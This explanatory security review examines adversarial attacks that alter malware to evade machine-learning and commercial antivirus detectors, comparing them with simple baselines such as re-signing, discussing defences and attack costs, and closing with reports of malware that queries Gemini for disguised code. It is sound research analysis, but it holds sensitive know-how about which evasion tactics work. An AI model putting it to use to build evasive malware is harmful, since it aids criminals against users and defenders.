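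A defender could also catch more malware by lowering the original detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the detector trained on generated samples. *Phantomware* doesn't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from what the detector learns about a family from those samples. Another of its experiments suggests that part of the gain doesn't depend on using the right family. When the method shifted benign programs towards a randomly chosen different family, it did worse than the normal version for 14 of the 23 families, but at least as well for the other nine.

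## When does evading a detector amount to a real threat?

An attack's success rate measures how often the detector assigns the wrong label. Criminals could profit from the attack only if several other conditions were also met, and any one of these can fail even when the others hold.

| Condition | Does resemblance to ordinary malware matter? |
|---|---|
| The altered program installs and runs | No |
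| It still does the harm the original did | No |
| It gets past the victim's other defences | Yes, though it can help either side |
| The attacker can learn enough about the detector | Only indirectly, because attackers who know less tend to change more |
| The attack is worth its cost compared with simpler methods | Mainly in bulk, because defenders can block samples with a shared trace together |

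An app can have ordinary features even if it crashes or runs without stealing anything, so resembling real malware doesn't show that a sample works. Broken samples can account for much of an attack's success rate. Allowing for them cut AdvDroidZero's rate against DREBIN from 84% to about 48%. Evidence on the other conditions comes mostly from commercial scanners and records of what criminals do.

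### How much does a new signature achieve?

Scano and colleagues uploaded 100 malicious Android apps to VirusTotal, which ran about 70 engines on each. On average, 27% of the engines flagged an app. DroidBreaker then altered the apps, submitting up to ten versions of each and using the number of engines that flagged each version to guide its changes. The average fell to 13%.

The team also tried something much simpler. Every Android app carries its developer's digital signature, and replacing the signature changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that scanners use to recognise known files. The code stays exactly the same. Re-signing alone lowered the average detection rate to 22%, so it accounts for about five of the 14 percentage points by which detection fell. The proportion varied a good deal between malware families:

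| Family | Engines flagging the original | After re-signing | After DroidBreaker | Share of the fall that re-signing achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joker | 23 | 14 | 8 | 60% |
| blacklister | 17 | 13 | 9 | 50% |
| dnotua | 19 | 14 | 6 | 38% |
| gappusin | 18 | 16 | 12 | 33% |
| firead | 17 | 15 | 8 | 22% |
| zdtad | 22 | 21 | 15 | 14% |

DroidBreaker lowered detection by about nine points compared with copies of the apps that were only re-signed. Comparing against the original apps would also credit the attack with the drop caused by re-signing alone. The apps came from research collections, so antivirus companies had probably known many of them for years and could recognise the exact files. A criminal releasing a new app doesn't face that problem, so the re-signed copies are the fairer starting point. Some of the nine-point drop may still come from taking the apps apart and rebuilding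 them, which wasn't done to the re-signed copies.

Re-signing also shows that malware can evade scanners without becoming any less typical. DREBIN's features don't include signatures, so a re-signed app has the same feature vector as its original, and the total variation distance between the original and re-signed apps is zero in that feature space. Yet an average of about four engines per app stopped flagging the malware after it was re-signed.

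On average, 73% of engines already missed the original apps. That share rose to 78% after re-signing and 87% after the attack, but nine or ten engines still flagged the average altered app. Four of the six families averaged fewer than the 11 detections that the ELSA dataset requires, so many of the altered apps could no longer enter it as malware.

These results don't show how often the malware would infect computers, because a company's installed product may stop a program that its engine passes on VirusTotal. VirusTotal gives each engine a file and records the verdict, but an installed product can also check where the file came from, watch what it does and block the servers it contacts. The installed product may also miss a program that the engine flags on VirusTotal, because a company may set its engine to be more suspicious there, where a false alarm doesn't interrupt a customer's work.

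The average also gives every engine equal weight, however many people use it, and engines that share technology are likely to make the same mistakes. However, Scano and colleagues report that well-known engines, including those from Symantec and Avast, missed most of the altered apps. They report no functionality test for the apps they uploaded, but DroidBreaker's 92% functional rate comes from apps it altered to evade research detectors.

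### A test on five Windows products

Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested antivirus products directly. Their attack, MalGuise, splits some of a Windows program's blocks of code and adds instructions that have no overall effect, which changes the map of which blocks can follow which. The team ran five products on a separate machine and tried the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen malicious programs. The success rates for each product cover only the programs it had detected before they were altered. A tuned version of the attack uses only the added instructions that had worked most often.

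| Product | Success rate, standard attack | Success rate, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.63% | 74.97% |
| McAfee | 48.81% | 52.49% |
| Comodo | 36.00% | 36.36% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% | 32.33% |
| Kaspersky | 11.29% | 13.36% |

The same attack was about six times as successful against one product as against another, so "evades commercial antivirus" is too vague to describe a threat.

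Ling and colleagues tested whether altered malware still behaved like the original by running each pair in a sandbox and comparing the sequences of system functions they called. To allow for chance differences between runs, they first ran unaltered malware twice and set a threshold that 99.5% of the repeat runs met. An altered program passed if its sequence differed from the original's by less than that threshold. Between 91.7% and 93.5% passed, depending on the detector they had been made to evade. Most failures involved malware with extra data after the end of the official file format, or code that didn't follow the usual conventions.

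The attack from *Malware Makeover* did much worse on the same test, with pass rates between 39% and 51%. Lucas and colleagues had found that all ten of their altered malware samples still behaved as before. If only half of the samples worked, all ten would pass about once in a thousand tries, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Ling's team used a stricter test, comparing the order of function calls, and may also have run the attack differently.

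The behaviour test covered MalGuise samples that had evaded research detectors, not those that had evaded the five products. If the latter kept their behaviour at the same rate, about 65% of the malware that Microsoft's product had caught could be turned into working, undetected versions. For Kaspersky, the figure would be about 10%.

The main results for the antivirus products include no simple control such as re-signing. One would probably have been useful, because more than 90% of the successful samples against McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV had only one altered block of code. Some of these products may have recognised the originals by an exact pattern, or signature, that almost any change in the right place would break. If so, part of the success came from breaking signatures rather than misleading a model.

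### Resemblance and the other defences

A model is usually one part of a larger system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Facebook uses against spam. In slides from a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the system's first layers block bulk attacks, while deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to get past every layer.

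Layered defences give more protection when they make different mistakes. If two defences each miss 10% of malware, 1% gets past both when their errors are independent, and 10% does when they miss the same programs. A sample that closely imitates benign software is more likely to mislead several defences at once than one that exploits a quirk of a single model.

Resembling known malware can get a sample caught. Ling's team tested three kinds of fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints so that defenders can spot near-copies. The defender had the original of every altered program. With a threshold that flags 1% of benign programs, fuzzy hashing caught between 26% and 50% of the altered malware, depending on the method. That false-alarm rate would be too high for many products, and at 0.1% fuzzy hashing missed nearly all of the altered malware. A drift detector poses the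 opposite problem for an attacker, because it can flag a sample that has changed too much.

A defender who knows exactly how MalGuise works can look for the traces it leaves. Ling and colleagues wrote two rules that together caught 68% of the altered malware and flagged 3% of benign programs. Among 10,000 benign programs and ten altered malware samples, the rules would catch about seven of the samples and raise about 300 false alarms.

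The team also tried cleaning programs with an existing tool that removes useless code and simplifies their structure. This test bears on the dispute about whether attacks should have to survive such cleaning. Cleaning lowered MalGuise's success rate by 17 percentage points against one research detector, 5 against another and 23 against the third, but the rate remained between 75% and 94%.

### What can an attacker find out?

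Many experiments let the attacker submit a sample, see its score and try again. Real systems often don't allow this. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users can't tell whether, when or why it has acted. A spammer whose post disappears hours later may not know which layer removed it, or whether a model was involved.

Antivirus products are easier to study because a criminal can install one on a private machine and test files against it, much as Ling's team did. Companies can make this harder by moving part of the analysis to their own servers, where they may notice someone submitting many versions of one program. Returning only a verdict, without a score, seems to help little. It lowered MalGuise's success rate by no more than one percentage point against two of the research detectors, and from 97.8% to 95.2% against the third when the attack used its tuned set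 of instructions.

Limiting the number of queries can hinder some attacks much more than others. With ten queries, DroidBreaker's average success rate was 96% on the APG dataset and 85% on the newer ELSA dataset, while AdvDroidZero's was 69% on APG and 11% on ELSA. Raising the limit to 40 queries increased AdvDroidZero's average on ELSA to 31%. None of these figures accounts for apps that stopped working after they were modified.

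### Do unrealistic samples overstate the threat?

Attack research may make detectors look weaker than they are, because so many of its samples could never exist or would not work. Scano and colleagues argue this for broken apps, and the evidence supports them. Success rates for feature vectors can be questioned for the same reason.

The objection is much weaker when "unrealistic" means only that the samples are unlike other malware. MalGuise's working programs would be just as harmful even if a statistical test could distinguish them from ordinary malware. Experiments can also understate a threat. MalGuise at first evaded MalConv in only 34% of cases, which on its own would suggest that MalConv is fairly robust. The rate rose to 98% after the team restricted MalGuise to the added instructions that worked best.

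An opposing view is that only working evasion matters, not resemblance to real malware. Scano and colleagues reason this way when they decline to require that altered apps look normal to an analyst. They are right about a single infection, because a trojan that steals a victim's bank codes does the same harm whether or not it is statistically unusual.

Resemblance matters again when researchers estimate how much malware a detector will miss. That depends on how much of the malware in circulation comes from the attack, which the success rate alone doesn't show. To measure that share, researchers would need to know what criminals send.

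Whether samples share recognisable traces also matters when criminals want to produce evasive malware in bulk. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that can "create a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks", not optimising an adversarial example. This requirement applies to the samples as a group, so an attack that leaves the same traces in every file, as AIMED may do, would suit these criminals poorly.

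### Do attackers need such methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that researchers have paid too little attention to what an attack costs. Fabio Pierazzi, who led the earlier work on the requirements for realistic attacks, is a co-author. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

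Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Real attacks can therefore look atypical even when nobody has optimised them against a model.

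The search could have missed some attacks, however, because the experts saw only pages with uncertain detector scores, not pages scored as clearly benign. Attacks that stop as soon as they cross the threshold would show up in such a sample, but those that continue past it for a safety margin might not. The data also concern phishing, not malware. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that attackers don't compute gradients, and they call for better forensic methods to identify adversarial examples.

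In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter phishing pages to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, yet it would rank as worse in studies that measure effort by the number of queries. In a review of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

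The comparison with cheaper methods can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a campaign reaches N devices, an infection is worth v, a cheap method gets past the defences on a share s₁ of devices, and an optimised attack does so on a share s₂. The optimised attack pays for its extra cost, c, if

N · v · (s₂ − s₁) > c.

If, to use invented figures, each infection earns $2 and the attack costs an extra $5,000, raising the share that gets past the detector from 20% to 60% pays for itself once the campaign reaches 6,250 devices. If a cheap method already gets 55% past the detector, the campaign has to reach 50,000 devices. This is another reason to compare the attack with a baseline such as re-signing, since s₂ alone doesn't show whether the attack is worth its extra cost.

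Easy evasion methods do not always work well. Ling and colleagues tried three existing tools that compress, encrypt or otherwise disguise programs. None evaded any of their research detectors more than 40% of the time, while MalGuise exceeded 97% against two of them. But 40% may be enough for a criminal who can send out several versions. Kaya's team found that unaltered malware evaded even the detectors trained on data from users' own machines about half the time.

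Published tools also spare attackers much of the engineering. Scano and colleagues are releasing DroidBreaker under a licence that forbids unethical use, but a criminal could ignore it. Ling and colleagues share MalGuise only with academic researchers whose identity they have verified.

Even if real attackers don't use gradients, they may still automate evasion. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, without computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks.

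Companies have to decide whether the risk justifies a more robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that many supposedly real-world cases involved no malice or never happened outside academia. In the version they published in 2025, Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

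z = A · p.

If a detector is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, replacing it with a robust model is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by less than 0.95 percentage points. Missing an attack often does more harm than an ordinary error, though. If it does ten times as much harm, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points.

The model assumes that attacks always succeed against the normal model and hardly ever against the robust one, which overstates the benefit of robust models. When Ling's team retrained their three detectors on MalGuise's samples, the attack still succeeded 51% to 83% of the time. The retraining barely changed ordinary detection, so z was close to zero. The remaining unknown is p, which none of these studies measured for malware.

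### Malware that uses language models

Incident reports from 2025 and early 2026 describe malware that superficially resembles the research attacks because it changes its own code or obtains new code while running. The Hacker News (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which regularly requests new, disguised versions of its code from Google's Gemini model. Google's Threat Intelligence Group thought this was probably meant to evade signatures. Evading signatures is a different aim from misleading a machine-learning detector, although a rewritten program might do both.

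TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* reports that Google saw APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, use the malware PROMPTSTEAL in a real operation in Ukraine. Google said it was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in the wild. PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator and queries the model for short commands that collect information. The commands may vary enough to escape a search for specific snippets of code, but the program doesn't rewrite itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* quotes Google's description of such tools as "still nascent".

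A third program, HONESTCUE, comes closest to the trial and error of a research attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as a downloader that requests code from Gemini and runs it in memory, leaving no copy on the disk. Google believes this is meant to weaken both network-based detection and static analysis. It found many samples, each slightly different from the last, all uploaded to VirusTotal by a single submitter who may have been testing them against antivirus engines. If so, the submitter was using VirusTotal's verdicts much as DroidBreaker does, but probably by hand. Google thinks one person or a small group was behind HONESTCUE and that it was still a proof of concept. As of February 2026, Google had seen no AI-enabled technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

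Experts can also mistake a research program for criminal malware. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says that the security company ESET at first took PromptLock for an active threat. PromptLock was ransomware that the university's researchers had built as a demonstration. A program's presence among suspicious files is therefore weak evidence that criminals made it. But PromptLock was not the product of an evasion attack, so the mistake doesn't show that altered samples look real.

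None of these reports compares the malware with samples from research attacks. PROMPTFLUX would be a good place to start because it saves its rewritten versions. Researchers could collect several generations, check which ones still work, and measure how far their features differ from those of the original and of other malware written in the same language. They could then do the same with versions that an evasion attack produced from the same starting program.
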